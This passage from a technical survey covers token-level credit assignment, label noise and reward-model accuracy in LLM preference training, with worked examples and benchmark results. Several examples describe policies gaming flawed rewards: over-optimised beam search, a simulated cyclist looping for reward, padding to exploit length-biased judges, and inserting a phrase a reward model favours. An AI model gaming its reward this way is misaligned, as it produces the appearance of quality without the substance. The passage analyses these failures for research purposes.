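Here $\Phi$, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to the text so far and equals zero when the response is complete. Equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and the same best policy. The researchers also proved that every family of equivalent rewards includes one with the log-ratio form that DPO uses, so DPO can represent any preferences that come from summed token rewards. However, preference data can identify only the family, not which reward in it generated the data.

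An invented example shows what DPO would learn with more data. A prompt asks for the capital and currency of Japan, and each answer has two tokens, "Tokyo" or "Kyoto" followed by "yen" or "won". "Tokyo yen" has a reward of 2, and the other three answers have a reward of 0. The reference policy gives both options for each token equal probability, and $\beta = 1$. With unlimited comparisons among all four answers, DPO would reach the ideal policy, which begins with "Tokyo" 81% of the time and follows it with "yen" 88% of the time. The log-ratio rewards in the correct answer are then $\log(0.81/0.5) \approx 0.48$ for "Tokyo" and $\log(0.88/0.5) \approx 0.57$ for "yen".

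Unlimited data would determine those two numbers, but not whether the original reward assigned 2 to "yen" and 0 to "Tokyo", or 3 to "Tokyo" followed by −1 to "yen" and −3 to "won".

A small dataset does not determine even the log-ratios. Suppose that the dataset compares only "Tokyo yen" with "Kyoto won". A policy can fit these comparisons by writing "Tokyo" 88% of the time and choosing the currency at random, or equally well by choosing the city at random and writing "yen" 88% of the time. The same data therefore allow all the credit to go to either the city or the currency. A comparison of "Tokyo yen" with "Tokyo won" would rule out the policy that chooses the currency at random, but real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible comparisons between long responses. Where comparisons are missing, a DPO model's log-ratios depend on how the network generalises.

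In theory, searching for the likeliest text under an ideal DPO policy is the same as searching for the text with the highest KL-penalised reward. An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues suggests that a trained model only partly meets this ideal, because its learned rewards were good enough for a light search but not for a thorough one. The researchers used beam search, which keeps several partial summaries at each step and extends the likeliest ones. With five beams, the summaries' win rate against the preferred summaries in the dataset rose by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 test prompts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often, which the researchers read as a sign of over-optimisation.

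A token in a preferred response can get a negative log-ratio reward without being a mistake. The average log-ratio reward over the tokens that the reference policy would write equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. In the example above, "Tokyo" gets 0.48 and "Kyoto" gets −0.95, for an average of −0.24. Developers often train the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses before they run DPO, so the average log-ratio of those responses then falls.

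### Redistributing reward without changing the best policy

The potential in the equivalence formula comes from older work on reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide a learner. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding a difference in potential at each step preserves the best policy. In text generation, this is because the intermediate potentials cancel when the extra rewards are summed over a response, leaving only the final potential minus the initial one. The final potential is zero and the initial one depends only on the prompt, so the total reward of every response to that prompt changes by the same amount.

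They also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the task.

In text, each partial response has only one history, so the result covers any redistribution that rewards tokens as they appear and preserves every response's total reward. The potential after each token is the cumulative reward under the new division minus the cumulative reward under the old one. Changing the token rewards from (0, 0, 0, 2) to (3, −1, 0, 0), for example, gives potentials of 3, 2, 2 and 0 after the four tokens.

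This makes some of the errors in the previous section less serious. RED gives each token a reward equal to the change in the reward model's score, so the scores of unfinished text act as potentials. If the reward model gives unfinished text the wrong score, RED rewards the wrong token, but the same complete responses remain best. An error in the score of a complete response can change which responses are best.

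A poor redistribution does affect learning. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a badly chosen potential can slow convergence and waste exploration, while one close to the true value of each position directs the learner to good choices early. Developers stop training long before a policy reaches its theoretical best, so slow learning can leave them with a worse model.

The guarantee also requires that rewards count equally wherever they fall, a condition that is easy to break. If an algorithm discounts later rewards by 1% per token, a reward 500 tokens away keeps less than 1% of its value, so moving it earlier changes the total the algorithm maximises. Language model developers commonly avoid this by not discounting.

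Each token's reward must also depend only on the text up to that token. Suppose a method reads the finished answer about Japan and gives "Tokyo" a reward of 2 if "yen" follows and 0 if "won" follows, but gives the currency no reward. The total for each answer is correct, but PPO credits a token only with rewards from its own position onwards, so neither "yen" nor "won" receives any signal and the policy does not learn to prefer "yen". ABC has a milder version of this problem because its attention weights come from the finished response, so later words can change the rewards of earlier ones.

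Rewards that don't preserve totals can change which policy is best. In a well-known case, a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect rewards indefinitely. Text can't return to an earlier state, but padding can have a similar effect, as when TLCR's policy wrote longer responses after the researchers removed negative rewards.

Selecting tokens by their rewards can also rank responses wrongly. Suppose response A has token rewards of (3, −1, 0, 0) and response B has (1, 1, 0.5, 0). B is better, with a total of 2.5 against 2, but a method that counts only the highest-scoring token would rank A first, by 3 to 1. If A's rewards were instead (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with the same total, the method would rank B first. The ranking therefore depends on how each response's total reward is divided among its tokens, which preference data can't determine.

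### The argument that one score is enough

If so many divisions lead to the same best policy, developers may not need one at all. The simplest algorithm for training on whole-response scores is REINFORCE. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its update for a sampled response as

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

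where $J$ is the expected reward and $b(x)$ is a baseline such as the average score for the prompt. The update makes every token likelier if the response beats the baseline and less likely otherwise. As *ARCA* (2026) explains, subtracting a baseline reduces variance without changing the average update, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled token.

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, proved that such updates are right on average even when the true rewards belong to individual tokens. Their Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem gives the gradient as

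$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y') \mid y'_{\le t} = y_{\le t}\big]\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $y'$ is a complete response consisting of the first $t$ tokens of $y$ and a continuation generated by the policy. The formula contains no token-level reward.

The proof starts from the ordinary policy gradient, which weights each token by its own reward plus the rewards expected after it. Adding a number that depends only on the earlier text to this weight doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one and so can't all rise together. He et al. add the earlier tokens' rewards, which makes each token's weight the total reward for the whole response.

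With token rewards of (3, −1, 0, 0), the rewards from the third token onward sum to 0 and the earlier ones sum to 2. With (0, 0, 0, 2), the rewards from the third token onward sum to 2 and the earlier ones sum to 0. The weight is 2 in both cases, so an algorithm that uses only the total loses nothing on average.

The theorem assumes that the response's score equals the accumulated token rewards, with the same discounting. This assumption fails if people care about something that the score omits. For example, a false statement in the middle of a solution may mislead a reader, but an automatic check that scores only the final answer would miss it. The theorem also doesn't establish that the score is correct, and following an unbiased gradient of a biased score leads to the wrong policy.

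He et al. suggest adding extra information, such as the output of a detector that marks the exact position of an error, to the response's total reward. They consider this theoretically equivalent to rewarding tokens separately, though they say separate rewards may help early in training. They also ask whether methods such as RTO and PRIME improve training because they assign credit more finely or only because their reward models add information. An experiment can distinguish these explanations only if it compares token-level rewards with the same information summed into one score.

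Real algorithms depart from the theorem in smaller ways. PPO's clipping and GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's scores both change the update. Because the standard deviation differs between prompts, GRPO's division gives some prompts more weight than others, though He and colleagues treat it as roughly a change of learning rate.

### Why an unbiased gradient may still be too noisy

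The inner average in the theorem covers many possible continuations, but GRPO and similar methods replace it with the score of the one response they sampled. He et al. acknowledge "an apparent margin of error" in this substitution. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) attributes the high variance of REINFORCE to the same cause, namely that every token gets the same return regardless of what it contributed.

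Whole-response scores can reveal decisive tokens quickly, but small contributions are hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose that solutions succeed 52% of the time with one word and 48% of the time with its substitute. Estimating this difference of 4 percentage points with a standard error of 2 points takes about 1,250 solutions with each word. If the success rates were 75% and 25%, six solutions with each word would put the difference at two standard errors.

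How fast the noise grows with length is less clear. Zhang argues in his survey that, with 100 turns and a reward of 0 or 1, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than with a single turn. He also writes that no multiplier based on length applies universally, because the variance also depends on the baseline, the kinds of responses sampled and how the updates for different actions correlate. The second claim is safer, since most tokens in a long response may be nearly certain and contribute little noise.

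He and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline at every token. The weight on a token then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y') \mid y'_{\le t} = y_{\le t}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y') \mid y'_{<t} = y_{<t}\big]$$

which is the expected score just after the token minus the expected score just before it. Their proposed algorithm, TRePO, estimates these averages by sampling continuations at selected positions and interpolating between them. This is close to what Math-Shepherd does for solution steps. The theorem removes the need for token-level rewards, but the less noisy version of the update still needs an estimate of each token's effect.

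A learned estimate can have less noise but more bias. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes this trade-off for PPO, whose value model lowers variance at the risk of optimising for biased rewards. Less noise can make up for an error in the size of a reward, but not for a consistent error in its sign. In the earlier example, a word raises the success rate by 4 points. With 50 solutions for each choice, the unbiased estimate has a standard error of 10 points and often has the wrong sign. A credit-assignment model that always reports 2 points for this word is biased but more useful. If it always reported −2 points, training would push the policy in the wrong direction however long it ran.

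### Random flips and systematic bias

The same distinction between size and sign applies to the preference labels. Suppose that people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, and that an annotator's labels are reversed at random 20% of the time. The observed preference for A is then

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

If the true preference for response A over response B is 80% and 20% of labels are flipped at random, the observed preference is 68%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference $p$ implies a reward gap of $\log(p/(1-p))$, so the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still ranks above B. More generally, a flip rate $\varepsilon$ turns a true preference $p$ into an observed preference of $\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)p$, which stays on the same side of 50% as $p$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

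If 20% of labels are flipped at random, an 80% preference for A falls to 68%, and establishing that A is ahead with the same confidence takes nearly four times as many labels. Strong preferences also shrink more than weak ones, because at this flip rate no observed preference can exceed 80% and no implied gap can exceed 1.39.

As a result, the reward gaps no longer add up. If A leads B by 1.39 and B leads C by 1.39, then A's true lead over C is 2.77. After the flips, the two smaller gaps sum to 1.51, but direct comparisons of A and C give a gap of 1.18. No set of rewards fits all three gaps, so the reward model learns a compromise. If developers know the flip rate, they can correct the loss for it.

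Annotators often make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) model this in *PORT* with an annotator that chooses the better response with probability $\sigma(\alpha\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true reward gap. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the annotator errs 27% of the time when the gap is 2 and 48% of the time when it is 0.2. The reward gap implied by these choices is $\alpha\,\Delta r$, so all gaps shrink by the same factor, and the gaps from response A to B and from B to C still sum to the gap from A to C. The policy then behaves as if the KL penalty were stronger.

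Systematic bias can do more damage than random error. Suppose a longer response has a true reward 0.5 lower than a shorter one, but the annotator's preference for length adds 1 to its score. The longer response now scores 0.5 higher, and the chance that the annotator prefers it rises from 38% to 62%. Collecting more labels from this annotator makes the estimate of 62% more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 38%.

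Training can magnify such an error. Under the KL-penalised objective, a reward gap of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the ideal policy should favour the shorter response by about 148 to 1, but the length bias makes it favour the longer one by the same odds. Random flips are much less harmful here. If they reduce a reward gap from 1.39 to 0.75, the policy still favours the better response by about 1,900 to 1, down from about a million to 1.

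Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, define bias as any difference between the probability that an AI annotator prefers a response and the probability that people do. When the two differ, DPO on the AI labels optimises the wrong objective, and they warn that mixing in a few human labels doesn't generally fix this. In the length example, replacing 5% of the AI labels with human ones lowers the observed preference for the longer response only from 62% to 61%. Human labels would have to make up more than half of the mixture for the shorter response to be preferred, so a small set of them is more useful for measuring the bias than for reducing it.

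### How wrong labels change the gradient

Flip rates can also vary from pair to pair, which covers both kinds of error in one formula. Let $z$ be a pair in its true order, $-z$ the same pair with the labels swapped, and $\eta(z)$ the probability that the annotator swaps them. Zhu and colleagues define the gradient bias as the average gradient on noisy labels minus the average gradient on correct ones:

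$$B(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\eta(z)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(-z;\theta) - \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)\big)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one pair. For DPO the expression becomes simpler. If $m(z)$ is the margin, meaning the summed log-ratio rewards of the better response minus those of the worse one, then the difference in the inner brackets equals $\nabla_\theta m(z)$ and

$$B(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\eta(z)\,\nabla_\theta m(z)\big]$$

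Training moves against the gradient, so this term lowers each pair's margin in proportion to its flip probability $\eta$. If the policy could adjust every pair separately, each margin would settle at $\log\big((1-\eta)/\eta\big)$, which is 1.39 for a flip probability of 20%, 0 for 50% and −0.41 for 60%.

Two annotators with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different policies. Suppose one annotator errs at random on 35% of pairs. The other favours longer responses, and errs on 10% of pairs when the longer response is better and on 60% when the shorter one is better. If both situations are equally common, each annotator is right 65% of the time. With enough data, a policy trained on the first annotator's labels ranks every pair correctly, while a policy trained on the second's ranks the wrong response higher whenever the shorter one is better, which is half of the pairs.

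The margin is a sum over tokens, so a swapped label also affects harmless words. Zhu and colleagues use the gradient bias to derive a rule that gives less weight to tokens with a high flip probability and a large gradient.

Random flips have a similar effect on labels for individual tokens. If an annotator randomly swaps 20% of the positive and negative labels behind TLCR's rewards, a reward of 0.8 becomes 0.48 and a reward of −0.4 becomes −0.24. The rewards keep their signs and ranking but lose 40% of their weight relative to any other term in the objective.

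These calculations assume that $\eta$ is known. Developers need evidence beyond the labels to estimate it, because an observed preference of 68% could come from a true preference of 80% with 20% of labels flipped, or from a true preference of 68% with none flipped.

### When data can identify a token's credit

Assigning credit to a token also requires evidence from outside the training record, because the record doesn't contain what would have happened with a different token in its place. Zhang's survey includes two formal results on when these outcomes can be compared, which apply to any unit of a response, from one token to a whole tool call.

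His first proposition describes an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of a unit's credit. A researcher restores the exact situation before the unit, runs the original once and a substitute once, and lets both continue under the same policy, scoring rule and sources of randomness. The estimate is the average difference in reward over many such runs. Changing the substitute or the continuing policy changes what the experiment measures, but using the same random numbers in both branches doesn't, and it may reduce the noise.

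Records of past responses can replace the experiment only if, within the same situation, the choice of action is unrelated to how well each action would have done, and both actions had some chance of occurring. When a language model samples a token from known probabilities, the sampling comes close to a randomised trial. But if the model almost never writes a particular token, the records will contain few or no examples of it to compare with the alternatives.

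The second proposition shows what can go wrong when the text leaves out something important. Suppose a hidden condition is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the model always chooses the matching action, and every response earns a reward of 1. The visible text is the same each time. The table below shows two possible worlds that have the same record and differ only in what the other action would have earned.

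| Hidden condition | Action taken | Reward observed | Reward for the other action in world A | Reward for the other action in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A, action 1 always earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns 1 only half of the time, so choosing action 1 over action 0 adds 0.5 on average. In world B, the effect is −0.5. No method that uses only the text, actions and rewards can determine whether action 1 raises or lowers the average reward, however many such records it has.

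Such gaps are most likely when a model uses tools, because the record may omit the contents of a database, the state of a web page or something the model saw earlier. In ordinary text generation, the prompt and the text so far usually contain nearly everything relevant, although Zhang notes that the model's internal state can still matter.

For these reasons, Zhang treats process reward models, AI judges and policy ratios as proxies until researchers calibrate them against real continuations or interventions. None of them tests the effect of a substitution, though they may still be useful for training.

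A feature of a solution can strongly predict that it is correct while doing little to make it correct. In a hypothetical example, solutions containing "let me check this" are correct 80% of the time and other solutions 60% of the time, mainly because the model writes the phrase when it is already doing well. A process reward model would rightly give the phrase a higher score. But if inserting the phrase into other solutions raises their success rate only from 60% to 62%, its causal effect is a tenth of the 20-point difference. A policy trained on the reward model's predictions would learn to write the phrase more often, with little improvement in accuracy.

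To calibrate such a model, researchers could insert or replace phrases in a sample of solutions, run the continuations and compare the measured effects with the model's scores. Zhang proposes that researchers state in advance which unit, substitute and continuing policy they mean and how large an error they would accept. A wrong sign would count against the claim. Near a success rate of 50%, measuring one token's effect to within a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 200 continuations with the token and 200 with its substitute. Measuring every token of a 23,000-token solution this way would take about 9.2 million continuations, so any practical check has to use a sample.

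This kind of calibration also depends on the scoring rule. If the judge that scores the finished continuations favours length, padding will get positive credit even in a careful experiment, because the experiment correctly measures the effect of padding on the judge's flawed score.

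## Measured accuracy of AI labels and learned rewards

Researchers measure the accuracy of a label or reward by comparing it with a reference, such as a person's choice between two responses, an expert's verdict on a solution step or another model's rating. The reference can also be wrong. Human references are common for whole responses, scarcer for solution steps and very rare for single tokens.

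### Agreement between AI annotators and people

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, tested 13 AI annotators on the PandaLM test set, which contains response pairs with human verdicts. The general-purpose models Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with people on 72.8% and 64.8% of pairs. The best result, 76.8%, came from FairJudge-8B, a small model the researchers trained specifically to judge. Larger models were not always more accurate. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, did worse than Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion and agreed with people on about 70% of pairs.

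Overall agreement can hide failures on rarer verdicts. The annotator PandaLM-7B's verdicts matched human ones on 65.8% of pairs, but its F1 score was 46.2. For each kind of verdict, F1 combines precision (the share of the annotator's verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of actual cases it identifies). The gap suggests that PandaLM-7B did much worse on rare verdicts than on common ones.

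Whether 70% agreement is good depends on how often people agree with each other. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), while an ideal annotator, which always picks A, agrees with a random person 80% of the time. If only 60% of people prefer A, the ideal annotator agrees with a random person 60% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of these two kinds of pair, even the ideal annotator would score 70%.

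A score of 70% against one human label per pair could come from a perfect annotator on divisive questions or a mediocre one on easy questions. Collecting several human labels for each pair would distinguish these cases and show which of the annotator's disagreements contradict a clear majority and which fall on pairs on which people disagree.

Some tests of AI annotators use no human verdicts. Yang and colleagues had people check their own benchmark of about 1,000 cases for record format and leaks from the training data, but not revise the verdicts. An annotator can score well on such a test by sharing the biases of the system that produced the labels. JudgeLM-7B, for example, scored 78.0% on its own project's test set, which Yang and colleagues class as a test of automated judging, and 66.8% on PandaLM's human verdicts. The two sets also contain different questions, so shared biases may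 explain only part of the gap.

### Position, length and self-preference

Researchers can measure position bias without any human labels by showing an annotator the same pair in both orders. If it must choose a winner and its choice changes with the order, exactly one of its two verdicts is right. Its accuracy, averaged over both orders, is therefore

$$(1-f)\,a + \frac{f}{2}$$

where $f$ is the share of pairs on which its choice changes and $a$ is its accuracy on the rest. An annotator that changes its choice on 20% of pairs and is right on 80% of the others has an accuracy of 74%, and it could not exceed 90% even if $a$ were 100%. But an annotator that never changes its choice may still be wrong, for example because it favours length.

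Answer length can substantially affect a model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a widely used automatic test. GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with its own, and the test reports the model's win rate with and without a statistical correction for length. When Zhou and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B-it before further training, its win rate was 38.1% without the correction and 51.1% with it, presumably because its answers were shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's.

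Correcting for length can also reverse a comparison between training methods. Starting from the same Gemma model, Zhou and colleagues found that RTO scored higher than DPO on the uncorrected win rate (68.7% against 66.9%) but lower on the corrected one (67.6% against 68.9%), though both differences are small. The correction is itself an estimate. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more useful information, and a correction that removes too much of the effect of length would penalise them.

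Self-preference, an annotator's tendency to favour its own responses or those of related models, could also bias AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo judges other models' responses against its own, so any self-preference would lower their win rates. Researchers need human verdicts on the same pairs to detect this bias, because the annotator's responses may win by being better. If people choose the annotator's responses 60% of the time and the annotator chooses them 70% of the time, the excess is 10 percentage points.

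These biases may explain only a small part of the disagreement with people. Yang and colleagues trained FairJudge in three stages, one of which taught it to ignore differences in order, length and formatting. Without that stage, its agreement with the human verdicts in PandaLM fell from 76.8% to 75.7%. However, the other stages may have reduced the same biases, and training can remove a bias on the training examples without removing it elsewhere.

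### Why published noise rates differ

Estimates of label noise in preference datasets range from under 2% to nearly half. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtained both extremes in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* using Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels to which a model assigns low probability.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Items | Flagged items | Estimated noise |
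|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The 6.09% for UltraFeedback describes labels on single responses, so it isn't the share of preference pairs in the wrong order. Pan and colleagues labelled a response positive if GPT-4's overall score for it, from 1 to 10, was above the median, and negative otherwise. If the median were 7, responses scoring 8 and 10 would both be positive, so swapping their scores would change no label. Responses scoring 7 and 8 would get opposite labels although GPT-4 rated them almost the same.

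Cleanlab's flags also measure how predictable the labels are, which is different from how accurate they are. If GPT-4 consistently scores long answers too highly, a model trained on those scores will learn to predict the biased labels with confidence, so Cleanlab is unlikely to flag them. Labels from many people with different tastes are harder to predict, and Cleanlab may flag a sincere minority opinion as an error. The low rate for UltraFeedback therefore suggests that GPT-4's labels are consistent, but it is weak evidence that they are right.

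The high rates for HH-RLHF and SHP may have another cause. Both datasets record which of two responses people preferred, so a rejected response can be good and lose only because the other was better. If each response then gets its own positive or negative label, many good responses have negative labels, which will be hard to predict with a model that sees one response at a time.

Papers on noisy preferences often quote a noise rate of 20–40% for common datasets. Counting every disagreement with a human verdict as an error gives similar rates. On the PandaLM test set, FairJudge-8B disagreed with the human verdict 23% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 35% of the time. But this method counts differences of taste and the human rater's mistakes as annotator errors. As the example with divided opinions shows, even an ideal annotator could disagree with the human verdict 30% of the time.

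A noise rate is therefore meaningful only if researchers say what they counted. The UltraFeedback estimate covers single-response labels that a model flagged as implausible, while a disagreement rate covers pairs on which two judges chose differently. Neither is the probability $\eta$ in the previous section's gradient formula, because measuring $\eta$ requires knowing the correct order of each pair. Pan and colleagues faced this problem when testing a training method for noisy labels. They treated the original labels as correct and deliberately flipped some, so any errors already in the test labels counted as correct.

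### Reward models on RewardBench 2

A reward model can add errors to those in its training labels. The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures how often reward models give the highest score to the right response. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations not used in earlier tests. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so a model that scores at random gets 25%.

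The reference differs by domain. For each domain, the table gives the source of the reference and the score of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest average (84.1%).

| Domain | Prompts | What decided which responses were right | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models that had to agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instruction-following | 160 | Code that tests a constraint, plus manual checks | 66.3% |
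| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then manual checks of every item | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o with written criteria, then manual checks of every item | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | Prompts altered to produce off-topic answers; researchers checked the method, not every item | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Manual checks of questions with several right answers | 81.2% |

The factuality score thus measures agreement with other AI models. Requiring two models to agree removes many errors if their mistakes are unrelated. If each is wrong 10% of the time, both are right on 81% of responses and both are wrong on 1%, so about 1.2% of the remaining labels are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, 10% of the labels are still wrong. Dropping the responses they disagree on also removes many of the hardest cases, which makes the benchmark easier than real use.

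The ties domain tests both how a reward model ranks answers and how far apart it scores them. For a prompt that asks for a colour of the rainbow, the model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. A model that ranks "red" and "green" above "brown" but scores "red" far above "green" would push a policy towards always answering "red".

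AI annotators and trained reward models had different strengths. Malik and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the responses, and it scored 89.8% in mathematics, compared with 77.6% for the top reward model, but only 80.5% on focus. Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9% on precise instruction-following, where code can check the answer exactly. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

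Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but part of that drop may come from the format. In the original, a model chooses between two responses, while in RewardBench 2 it must rank the right response above three wrong ones. A reward model that ranks the right response above any given wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent ($0.9^3$). Mistakes on the same prompt tend to be correlated, so the true figure would lie between 73% and 90%. The rest of the drop reflects harder questions and perhaps developers' tuning of their models to the older benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks were less closely correlated for other developers' models than for their own, which may be a sign of such tuning.

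### From benchmark scores to useful rewards

Malik and colleagues also tested whether reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores pick better responses in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several responses and a reward model picks one. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers, wrote 16 responses per prompt across seven tests, and each of 113 reward models picked from them. The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with the quality of the responses they picked, at 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

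The relationship between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the trained model's performance was much weaker for PPO. The researchers trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models. Its average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, with averages close to the 60.3 reached by a version trained with DPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped little or not at all.

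Results depended mainly on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family. They dropped sharply when Malik and colleagues trained the Tulu policy with a reward model based on Llama Instruct, or with one whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a good reward model instead of using the model itself. This advice is based on one 8-billion-parameter policy, although they saw the same weak relationship with other benchmarks.

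The difference between best-of-N sampling and PPO makes sense. Best-of-N sampling needs a reward model to rank finished responses from a fixed language model. During PPO, the policy changes, so its responses can become less like those in the benchmark, and the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as the order of the scores.

### Step labels and process reward models

In mathematics, labels can be checked against a more precise reference, because an expert can often say whether a given step is right. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions. They used hard labels and generated the continuations with each of seven Qwen models in turn.

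These labels matched the human ones on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Among the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, accuracy barely rose with size, from 61.0% at both 7 billion and 14 billion parameters to 63.1% at 32 billion. Xie and colleagues attribute the errors to continuations that recover from wrong steps and continuations that fail after correct ones. Discarding those in which an AI judge found a recovery raised accuracy only to between 67% and 71%.

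Part of the mismatch arises because Monte Carlo labels estimate a model's chance of success rather than whether a step is correct. A label that is wrong about a step's correctness may still estimate the expected outcome well. Developers who want to reward progress towards the answer therefore need a different test from those who want to penalise false statements.

ProcessBench tests for false statements. It contains solutions to problems from four mathematics collections, which range from grade-school exercises to Olympiad problems. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the whole solution as correct. Later steps don't count, because it is unclear what would make a step correct once it builds on a mistake. The benchmark's F1 score combines two accuracies:

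$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{error}}\,a_{\text{correct}}}{a_{\text{error}} + a_{\text{correct}}}$$

$a_{\text{error}}$ is the share of faulty solutions in which a model finds the first wrong step, and $a_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A model that accepts every solution gets an $a_{\text{correct}}$ of 100% and an F1 score of zero. The table gives results reported by Xie and colleagues. The two accuracies are for Omni-MATH, the collection with the hardest problems.

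| Model | Source of step judgements | First errors found (Omni-MATH) | Correct solutions accepted (Omni-MATH) | Average F1 on all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo labels with extra filtering | 55.2% | 83.0% | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted AI annotator | 45.2% | 65.6% | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted AI annotator | 36.6% | 90.9% | 61.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo labels | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |
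| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Implicit rewards from final answers | 23.1% | 19.1% | 31.3 |

The Math-Shepherd model accepted most correct solutions but found the first error in only about one in seven faulty Omni-MATH solutions. This pattern is expected from hard labels, which mark many wrong steps as correct. By contrast, EurusPRM-Stage2, which uses the kind of implicit reward described for PRIME, accepted only 19.1% of the correct solutions and reported errors in the rest. Both models learned from checks of final answers, which don't show where a solution went wrong.

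The Qwen team's process reward model, trained on filtered Monte Carlo labels, performed much better than Math-Shepherd's, but it still missed the first error or put it at the wrong step in 45% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions. Filtering may not explain the whole advantage, because the Qwen model's training set was also more than three times as large.

An AI annotator's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers question it. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) scored each possible location of the first error using the probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave to marks for correct and incorrect steps. Scoring one solution at a time this way gave an average F1 of about 37 on ProcessBench. They then trained a process reward model on the same language model's joint scores for batches of solutions, without human labels or answer checks, and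 it reached an average F1 of about 48. The language model evidently held useful information about errors that the simpler method didn't extract.

### When step accuracy matters for choosing answers

Better error detection does not always make a process reward model more useful. Gadetsky and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight solutions to each problem and used several reward models to choose one. Averaged over three tests, the chosen solution was right 60.4% of the time with Math-Shepherd and 60.6% with Qwen's process reward model, although their scores on ProcessBench, which measures error detection, differ by 42 points. Perfect selection would have reached 69.1%.

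Xie and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on four tests, where the better error detector did have an advantage. Qwen's process reward model chose the right answer 76.1% of the time, and Math-Shepherd 71.9%. The most common of the eight answers was right 75.8% of the time. Selecting with Math-Shepherd was worse than generating a single answer with the likeliest token at each step, which was right 72.7% of the time.

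The two experiments used different language models, problems and ways of combining step scores, so they don't isolate a cause. Gadetsky and colleagues used only the score of the last step. That score needs to reflect whether the solution ended well, but not where it went wrong. Xie and colleagues averaged the scores of all steps for most reward models, including these two, so errors in the middle steps could affect which solution was chosen. Neither experiment tests credit assignment directly, because a reward model can select the right solution even if it misidentifies where the others went wrong.

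### The missing reference for tokens

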